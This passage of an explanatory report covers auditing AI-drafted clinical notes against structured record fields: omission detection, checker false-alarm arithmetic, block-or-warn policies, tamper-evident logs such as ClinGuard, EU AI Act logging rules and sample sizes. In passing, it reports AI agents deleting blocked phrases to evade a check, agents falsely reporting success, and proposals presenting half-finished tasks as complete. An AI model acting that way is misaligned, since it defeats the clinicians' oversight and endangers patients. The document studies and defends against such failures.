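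The eight designs ranked the flawed note below the good one 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would score 50%. In practice, a hospital has a single note and no perfect copy to compare it with. On the harder test of judging each note alone, the best design with an acceptable false-alarm rate flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

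Rewording the prompt and asking repeatedly didn't solve the problem. What helped was to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing facts and checking each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that tells the model to do both, with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

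Even the best method missed nearly two thirds of these notes. Both methods that list facts failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. This is common, since 32% of the facts in the complete notes appeared in more than one place.

The eight designs used one model with its reasoning switched off, to match the cost limits of deployed products. Another company's model did better with one of the same prompts, catching about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms. Performance therefore varies between models, although both were worse at catching omissions than false statements. People may not have the same difficulty with omissions. In the study of AI-drafted messages to patients described earlier, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both.

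Checking summaries against a list of facts from clinicians works well. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians listed the key facts of each case, and a panel of language models checked whether a summary contained them. The panel's agreement with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.67 for a single physician.

For the most dangerous omissions, the record already contains such a list, which includes Ms Lind's allergy entry and her active prescriptions. A program can find these omissions by looking for each entry in the summary. A checker needs to do this as well as compare the summary's sentences with the record's fields to find false statements.

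### Two conflicts in a hundred claims

A checker with impressive accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms, because most claims in a note are fine. Take some invented figures. A note contains 100 claims, two of which conflict with a field. The checker catches 90% of conflicts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the other claims (its specificity). For each note, it will produce on average:

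- true flags: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- false flags: 98 × 0.05 = 4.9

Only 27% of the flags are right. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see 134 flags, 98 of them false, and would soon start to ignore them.

The clinic could instead check only five claims in each note, such as those about allergies, blood thinners and insulin. If 2% of these claims also conflict with a field, the totals for 20 notes are:

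| What the software checks | Specificity | True flags a day | False flags a day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 claims per note | 95% | 36 | 98 | 27% |
| Five high-risk claims per note | 95% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |
| The same five, with a more exact check | 99% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 65% |

Checking fewer fields cuts the interruptions from 134 to about seven a day, but the share of flags that are correct doesn't change. To raise that share, the clinic must choose fields where conflicts are more common or make the check more exact. An exact check is easier to build for a few coded fields than for everything in a note. Checking fewer fields also misses about 34 real conflicts a day that the broad check would have caught. This is acceptable only if those conflicts matter much less than those in the fields the clinic still checks.

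Real notes may contain more conflicts than the invented ones. At EHR-ReasonCon's rate of 14%, about three quarters of the same checker's flags would be correct. But many of the correct flags would concern small differences in time, which a doctor might regard as false alarms.

Long lists of checks have caused false alarms in practice. Fox and colleagues tried a simple method that drew about 62 facts from each transcript and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, largely because no sensible note contains everything people mention in a consultation.

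### Checks that need no language model

Ordinary code can do some of this checking. It can compare a dose in the text with the dose in the field, multiply the dose by the frequency to check a daily total, or search a draft for "no known drug allergies" when the allergy list contains an active entry. That last check would have caught the sentence in Ms Lind's summary. These checks always give the same result for the same input, so a hospital can test them thoroughly and explain every flag.

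Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, tested the approach on medical research papers. Their 21 small programs check, for example, whether a cited article exists and whether the numbers in the text match the source table. The programs found all 27 defects the researchers had planted and raised no false alarms on the matching clean files. A language model with a single general prompt found 11 of the 27.

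The comparison gave the programs an advantage, because the researchers had written them to detect particular kinds of defect, and many of the defects the model missed were in computer code or reference lists, where the prose did not show them. Patient notes are also much less orderly than research papers. A search for "no known drug allergies" would miss "no history of medication reactions", and no list of phrases will cover every way to imply that a patient tolerates penicillin.

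### Should one model judge another?

A language model can recognise a paraphrase, and it works fast. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a model that scored summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about ten minutes. The model's scores agreed closely with the physicians' (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

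There are three reasons for caution. First, the verdict depends heavily on the instructions, as the scribe audit showed. Second, the judge may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. Nam and colleagues argue that a model asked to check its own citation has the same blind spots that produced it, and in the VeriFact preprint the same Llama model wrote the summaries and judged them. Third, a judge that reads the whole chart may give too much weight to repeated statements, as models did in the experiments on conflicting sources.

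It is probably best to divide the work between the model and ordinary code. The model finds the sentences about allergies and translates each into a coded claim, such as "drug allergies: none". The code then fetches the field and compares the two. In *Dossier: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy*, a model turns a claim into a database query without seeing the record, and a physician can inspect the rows the query returns. The model can still misread the sentence, but it doesn't get to decide that the 2019 note is correct.

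### Block the signature or only warn?

A check can prevent the doctor from signing, show a warning or do nothing visible. Nam and colleagues' software stops at every failed check, which makes sense for a research paper because nobody is waiting for treatment. No comparable study seems to have tested which checks should block a clinical note, so the following division is a suggestion based on the evidence above:

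| Finding | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drafted order conflicts with a confirmed, high-risk allergy | Block until the doctor changes the order or gives a reason | The comparison is exact and the error could be fatal |
| The draft gives an allergy or a high-risk dose that differs from the field | Block until the doctor corrects the text, proposes a change to the field or explains why both should stand | The comparison is exact, but either source could be wrong |
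| The summary omits the allergy list | Insert the list from the field | The software already has the answer |
| A sentence seems to imply that the patient tolerates the drug | Warn, and show the allergy entry beside the sentence | The model may have misread the sentence |
| The draft mentions a drug that has no entry | Offer to draft a proposal, without interrupting | The note may contain new information, or the search may have stopped too early |
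| Two times differ by an hour | Show nothing | The difference rarely affects treatment |

A block should require the doctor to address a mismatch between the note and the field, but let the doctor decide how. If the doctor could sign only after making the text match the field, any error in the field would be copied into the note. A hurried doctor could also get around the block by deleting the allergy sentence, as some AI agents in the radiology simulation did with blocked phrases. The doctor should be able to explain the decision in a few words, especially in an emergency.

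The clinic has to set the confidence level at which the software interrupts staff with a warning. Martin-Loeches and Cai suggest starting with the number of alerts that staff can handle and setting the threshold to match. They also suggest that the software abstain when its estimate is too uncertain, and that it display and count each abstention so that nobody mistakes the lack of a warning for a clean result. In the invented example, a limit of seven flags a day would rule out checking all 100 claims in every note but allow checking the five that matter most.

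## Logs, sampling and planted conflicts: how to audit for silent overrides

A hospital can count the times its checking software blocks a signature or shows a warning, but a silent override leaves no event to count. Ms Lind's allergy entry is the same before and after the visit when her doctor gives her amoxicillin, so a log of changes to that field is blank for that day. To find such cases, a clinic has to record what people and software relied on as well as what they changed.

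### What the log needs

For each AI-written text and the decisions that follow it, the clinic should record:

- the values in the relevant fields at that moment, with their version numbers;
- the fields and notes that the model received;
- the text it produced;
- the version that the clinician signed, and the edits;
- the value that the later decision used;
- every conflict that anyone or anything flagged, who closed it, and how.

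The first two items have to be separate because a field the model never opened won't appear among its inputs. The value used is the hardest item to record. A program can list the inputs to a draft order, but when a person uses the value, the log can only show what was on the screen.

Suppose Ms Lind's doctor gives her a first dose from the clinic's cupboard before signing an order, so the allergy check never runs. The log entry for the visit might look like this:

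| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Visit | 14 September 2026, number 0914-07, Ms Lind |
| Field at 09:02 | Allergy entry, version 3: penicillins, confirmed, high risk, anaphylaxis |
| Model's inputs | 15 notes, including the 2019 note; no allergy entry |
| Model's output | 09:03, summary with "No known drug allergies", citing the 2019 note; 09:16, draft order for amoxicillin |
| Inputs to the draft order | The summary and the transcript of the visit |
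| Screens the doctor opened | 09:05, summary; allergy list not opened |
| Decision | 09:19, first dose of amoxicillin given, recorded under Dr Hale's login |
| Signed note | 09:21, Dr Hale's login; 12 words changed, allergy line unchanged |
| Conflicts flagged | None |
| Allergy entry at 09:30 | Version 3 |

An investigator who hears that Ms Lind had a reaction can work backwards from the dose:

1. The visit number connects the dose to the draft order, whose inputs included the summary but not the allergy entry.
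2. The summary contradicted version 3 of the entry, which was in the field when the model wrote it.
3. The entry is still at version 3 and nobody flagged a conflict, so the log contains neither a correction nor an open decision to depart from the field.
4. The assistant never requested the allergy entry, so the first thing to fix is how it gathers data. If version 3 had been among its inputs, the investigator would examine how the model chose between the sources.
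5. The investigator replaces the sentence with the field's value and reruns the drafting step, perhaps 20 times each way because the output varies. If the assistant now drafts a different antibiotic, its order depended on the sentence.

The clinic can then search the log for every other summary that the assistant wrote without reading the allergy list.

The doctor's reasoning is uncertain. She didn't open the allergy list, but she may have asked Ms Lind about allergies aloud. Even if she had opened the list, the log wouldn't prove that she read it.

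### Protecting the log

The log should be append-only, meaning software can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. Anyone who finds a mistake adds a new entry that refers to the earlier one.

The author's name has to come from the login, not the text, because a model can write "Reviewed by Dr Hale" even if Dr Hale hasn't seen the note. A login identifies only an account, and a colleague may use a computer that someone left unlocked, but a login is much harder to produce by accident than a sentence.

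The server that holds the record should log each request it answers from the assistant, and the assistant's account should not have permission to edit the log. If the assistant wrote the entries itself, they would repeat its mistakes, like the false reports of success in AppWorld.

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a log with most of these protections. ClinGuard is software that supervises AI agents as they coordinate care, for example by referring hospital patients to nursing facilities. It checks each action an agent proposes and stores a decision record, which includes:

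- the data available at that moment, as pointers plus a hash;
- the evidence and the version of each rule applied;
- the alternatives considered and the reasons for rejecting them;
- any conflicts and how the software resolved them;
- the verdict, the required sign-offs and the result of the action.

In one example, an agent proposes to send a referral without a required screening form. The record lists the rule the proposal broke, the resulting instruction to obtain the form, and the case manager whose approval is pending.

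Each log entry also contains the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone alters entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. But someone with full control of the system could recompute all the later hashes, or delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to send the latest hash regularly to an outside party, use storage that can't be overwritten, and keep a read-only copy for its oversight staff.

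The design has two gaps for Ms Lind's clinic. A hash can show whether old data have changed, but nobody can recover the data from it, so the clinic must also keep earlier versions of its fields. ClinGuard creates its records for proposed actions, so it would cover the draft order but would need to be extended to cover a summary that a doctor only reads.

### What standards and laws require

HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* defines a standard format for log entries in health software. The Release 6 text is still a ballot draft, and Release 5 is the current version. An entry must give the type of event, when it was recorded, at least one participant and the system that reported it. It can also reference the data involved, and HL7 says these references should point to a specific version. That would let the clinic record "allergy entry, version 3" rather than just "allergy entry".

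HL7 expects several systems to log the same event, so a missing or contradictory log entry can reveal a problem. If the assistant's log lists the allergy entry as an input but the server has no record of sending it, an investigator should trust neither log until someone explains the difference.

HL7 advises logging a search request but not the contents of the results, which avoids duplicating sensitive information but makes override audits harder. The reasoning is that an investigator can run the search again, but a repeated search may return current data. If someone corrected an allergy entry on Tuesday, a search on Wednesday wouldn't reproduce what the assistant received on Monday. Logging the identifier and version number of each result would solve this without copying its contents.

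The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after its release and monitor its operation. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The article does not apply to an assistant in neither group.

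According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation that postponed the deadlines to these dates took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says one reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By then, European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

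Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Their logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record. A vendor could plausibly log times, errors and model versions but omit the field values that an override audit needs.

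*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that when people and AI work together, logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough to comply with Article 12. This is the paper's interpretation, and regulators don't have to accept it. The paper proposes recording who had authority at each stage, when a person checked the work, how misunderstandings were repaired, and who made the final decision, and it uses the Air Canada chatbot case as one illustration. HL7's *Resource Profile* (2026), an early draft, adapts the AuditEvent format for AI systems.

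Rules for drug records are older and more specific. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* sets US requirements for electronic records that companies keep under food and drug regulations. The software must automatically keep an audit trail showing when anyone creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier value, and the company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record. Companies must also check that anyone who alters or signs a record is authorized to do so, and have written policies that hold people responsible for their electronic signatures.

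These are good rules for writing to records. But they don't require the audit trail to cover reading, so even a complete trail might not show that the assistant never opened the allergy entry. The European Commission is revising its own rules for computer systems in drug manufacturing, with stronger controls on audit trails. The drafters had about 2,900 comments to review, according to GMP Publishing.

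### Three ways to look for overrides

A log contains the evidence, but someone still has to look for the overrides. There are three main methods, and each has a different blind spot:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a random sample of signed text with the fields | How often the two conflict in ordinary work | Whether anyone acted on the conflict, unless reviewers also follow the later decisions |
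| Plant known conflicts in a test system | What share of them each safeguard catches | How often conflicts occur in real records |
| Trace back from harmful events | Overrides that hurt someone, including kinds nobody expected | How many overrides did no harm |

**Random samples.** Reviewers draw signed notes at random and compare their claims with the field values from the time of signing, since the fields may have changed later. They should use the signed text rather than the draft because the doctor may have corrected it. For each conflict, they check whether a decision used the text's value and whether a flag was logged, to determine whether the conflict became a silent override.

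The override rate an audit finds depends on which notes it samples. A patient with no allergies has no allergy entry to override, so including many such patients makes the rate look low. A clinic worried about allergies should sample drug decisions for patients with an allergy on file.

**Planted conflicts.** In a test copy of the record system with invented patients, the clinic knows where every conflict is and can calculate what share the assistant, the checking software and the clinicians each catch. Planting conflicts in real charts would be dangerous, because someone might act on one. A set based on Ms Lind's case could include:

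| Planted case | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Notes and field agree (control) | No flag |
| One old note denies the allergy | The summary gives the field's value |
| Ten recent notes contain a pasted denial | The same, despite the repetition and new dates |
| A note says she took amoxicillin without trouble | The software shows the note and the entry together |
| An allergist's letter shows that the field is out of date | The assistant proposes a change to the field |
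| The summary omits allergies | The software inserts the allergy list |

An assistant that always repeated the field would do well on the test if the letter were left out, and software that flagged everything would do well if there were no control.

Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard this way. They took 300 proposals from an AI agent and altered each in five ways, such as inventing a policy number, using outdated patient data, or reporting a half-finished task as complete. A fault counted as caught only if the relevant check fired on the altered proposal and not on the original. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on real hospital records.

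With the synthetic patients, the check caught 99% to 100% of four kinds of fault but only 56.5% of missing prerequisites. The last figure is low partly because of the scoring. The original proposals already lacked some required documents, so the check often flagged both the original and the altered version, which did not count as a catch. In 95% of these cases, though, the added fault changed the verdict from a request for revision to a block.

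Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the rules that ClinGuard enforces, so the high scores mainly show that the rules work as written. They recommend testing it with independently chosen faults. No transaction in their tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the results don't show how the software handles a complete and correct request. Three of the researchers have applied for a patent on the system. In a planned trial at Duke, the software will first draft actions without executing them, and clinicians will label the faults that arise naturally.

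People who know they are being tested with planted conflicts may also be more careful than usual. A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence, because software that catches all 30 planted conflicts could still be missing up to about 10% of similar conflicts.

**Tracing back from harm.** Investigators start with an allergic reaction, a complaint or an emergency treatment and trace the log backwards, as in Ms Lind's case. They can also search for sequences that suggest harm, such as an adrenaline injection within an hour of a new antibiotic. This method can reveal failures involving conflicts that no one thought to plant. But most overrides probably cause no recognised harm, and staff may not report those that do. Investigators who know the outcome may also judge an ambiguous note too harshly. As with copied text, harmful cases alone don't show how dangerous a type of conflict is.

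### How many cases are enough?

Suppose reviewers check n decisions at random and find no silent overrides. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

| Decisions checked, no overrides found | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
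| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A hospital therefore needs to check about 3,000 cases and find no silent overrides to support a claim that fewer than one decision in 1,000 contains one. If it finds one override, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases checked, so it needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim.

The formula holds only if reviewers catch every override. If they catch only 60%, the limit becomes 3/(0.6n), and the hospital needs 5,000 cases instead of 3,000. The hospital can estimate the share they catch by adding invented charts that contain known conflicts to the reviewers' sample.

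The cases must also be independent. Ten decisions by one doctor tend to resemble each other because the doctor has the same habits. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per doctor and r is the correlation between them. With ten cases per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 cases count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper limit is nearly 0.2%.

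Automated checkers can reduce the work, but the hospital also has to sample the notes they pass. Suppose software screens 30,000 notes and flags 300. Reviewers check 300 of the other 29,700 and find no conflicts. The upper limit on the conflict rate among the unflagged notes is 1%, so the software could still have missed nearly 300 conflicts.

### Measures and how they mislead

A hospital that audits regularly will want a few numbers to follow over time:

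| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per 1,000 notes | 1,000 × conflicts found ÷ notes checked | Rises when the checker improves or the review standard becomes stricter; falls when staff leave fields empty |
| Share closed | Conflicts with a recorded resolution ÷ conflicts flagged | Staff can close conflicts in bulk without reading them; conflicts nobody flagged don't count |
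| Time to closure | Median time from flag to resolution | Ignores conflicts that are still open; a very short time may mean that nobody looked |
| Share closed in favour of the text | Conflicts settled by adopting the text's value ÷ conflicts closed | A high share may mean outdated fields or careless approval |
| Silent overrides per 1,000 decisions | 1,000 × silent overrides found ÷ decisions checked | Depends on guesses about which value a person used |

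Time to closure can look much better than it should if it counts only closed conflicts. If a clinic flags ten conflicts, closes six within an hour and leaves four open for months, the median for the closed ones is under an hour. The clinic should report the number and age of open conflicts alongside that median.

The share of conflicts closed in favour of the text is the best indicator of whether prose is displacing fields, but there is no correct value for it. A high share is a good result if the fields are often out of date, as in the penicillin testing study. To interpret the share, the clinic has to check some of the closed conflicts against a third source, such as the patient or a test result.

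Near-total approval is similarly ambiguous in ClinGuard, because the agent may have learned the local rules or the checks may have stopped working. Wu and colleagues therefore set an alarm that goes off when a unit departs from its own baseline, or when its approvals reach 100% without a recent change in policy.

For slow changes, they use a cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses and ignores isolated ones:

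new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this week's rate − baseline − allowance)

With a baseline of 12 conflicts per 1,000 notes and an allowance of 2, one bad week at 18 raises the sum from 0 to 4, and a normal week at 11 brings it back to 1. Five weeks in a row at 15 raise it from 0 to 5. An alarm set at 5 would go off for the lasting increase but not for the single bad week, even though the bad week had a higher rate.

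### Costs

Logging poses a serious privacy risk, because a log of what the model read and wrote is partly a second medical record. HL7 calls for tight access control and suggests masking some details when patients ask to see their logs. The clinic can reduce the risk by storing references to fields and notes instead of copies. It still has to store the generated text in full, because a model may not produce the same words again.

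The log also tracks staff, showing which screens each doctor opened and how quickly they signed. If managers use this to discipline people, doctors may learn to open the allergy list without reading it, which would make the log less useful as evidence. A clinic could limit individual data to safety investigations and give managers only totals.

The checks and logging need little computing time and storage by comparison. If each entry takes 20 kilobytes, a million entries a year fill 20 gigabytes. In Wu and colleagues' tests on one workstation, the language model took up most of a transaction's time, and all the checks and logging took less than 1%. Verifying a chain of 100,000 entries took about two thirds of a second.

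The bigger problem may be reliability. ClinGuard doesn't authorise any change if it can't write to its log, so a log failure blocks all changes. That delay is reasonable for a referral but not for an emergency drug. For summaries, the clinic could display the structured fields without AI text until the log is running again.

Staff time is likely to be the largest expense. At five minutes per case, 3,000 cases take 250 hours, and disputed ones need a clinician. A clinic could spread this over a year by reviewing 250 cases a month, which takes about 21 hours. But if the vendor replaces the model after six months, the first 1,500 cases apply to a model the clinic no longer uses. Even if the remaining 1,500 are all clean, they support an upper limit of only 0.2% on the new model's override rate. Planted conflicts are quicker to repeat, so the clinic can run them before each update and use the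 slower random sample to check the new version on real patients.
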